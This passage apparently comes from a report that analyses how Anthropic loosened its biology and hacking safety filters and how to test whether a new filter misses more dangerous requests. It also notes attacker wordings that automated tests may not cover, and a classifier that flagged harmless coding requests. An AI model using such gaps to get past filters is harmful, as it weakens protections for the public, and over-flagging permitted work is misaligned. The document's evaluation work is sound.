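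To stay below 1 in 10,000, the new filter can miss at most one more dangerous request per 10,000 than the old one. Anthropic could run both filters on the same dangerous test requests and count those that only the new filter misses. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 test requests with no new misses. Anthropic could feasibly do this by generating the requests automatically, though real attackers may word theirs in ways the tests don't cover. No attack is known to have followed the change, but on these assumptions four months without one would have been very likely even if the new filter were much worse.

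In September, Anthropic also said some users would see roughly 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of an AI routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This commercial pressure to loosen safeguards is a reason to want evidence about missed attacks as well as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't always give in to it, however. When it redeployed Fable 5, it added a hacking classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, and it acknowledged this drawback.

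The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change to the biology filter a careful bet. The change was less risky than the 85% figure suggests, because the filter still diverted dual-use research requests. Anthropic has since created a verification programme that gives approved users access to models with looser safeguards for professional work in the life sciences. This loosens the filter for people less likely to misuse the model and keeps it in place for everyone else. The programme's safety depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and protects their accounts, and Anthropic can test both without waiting for an attack.
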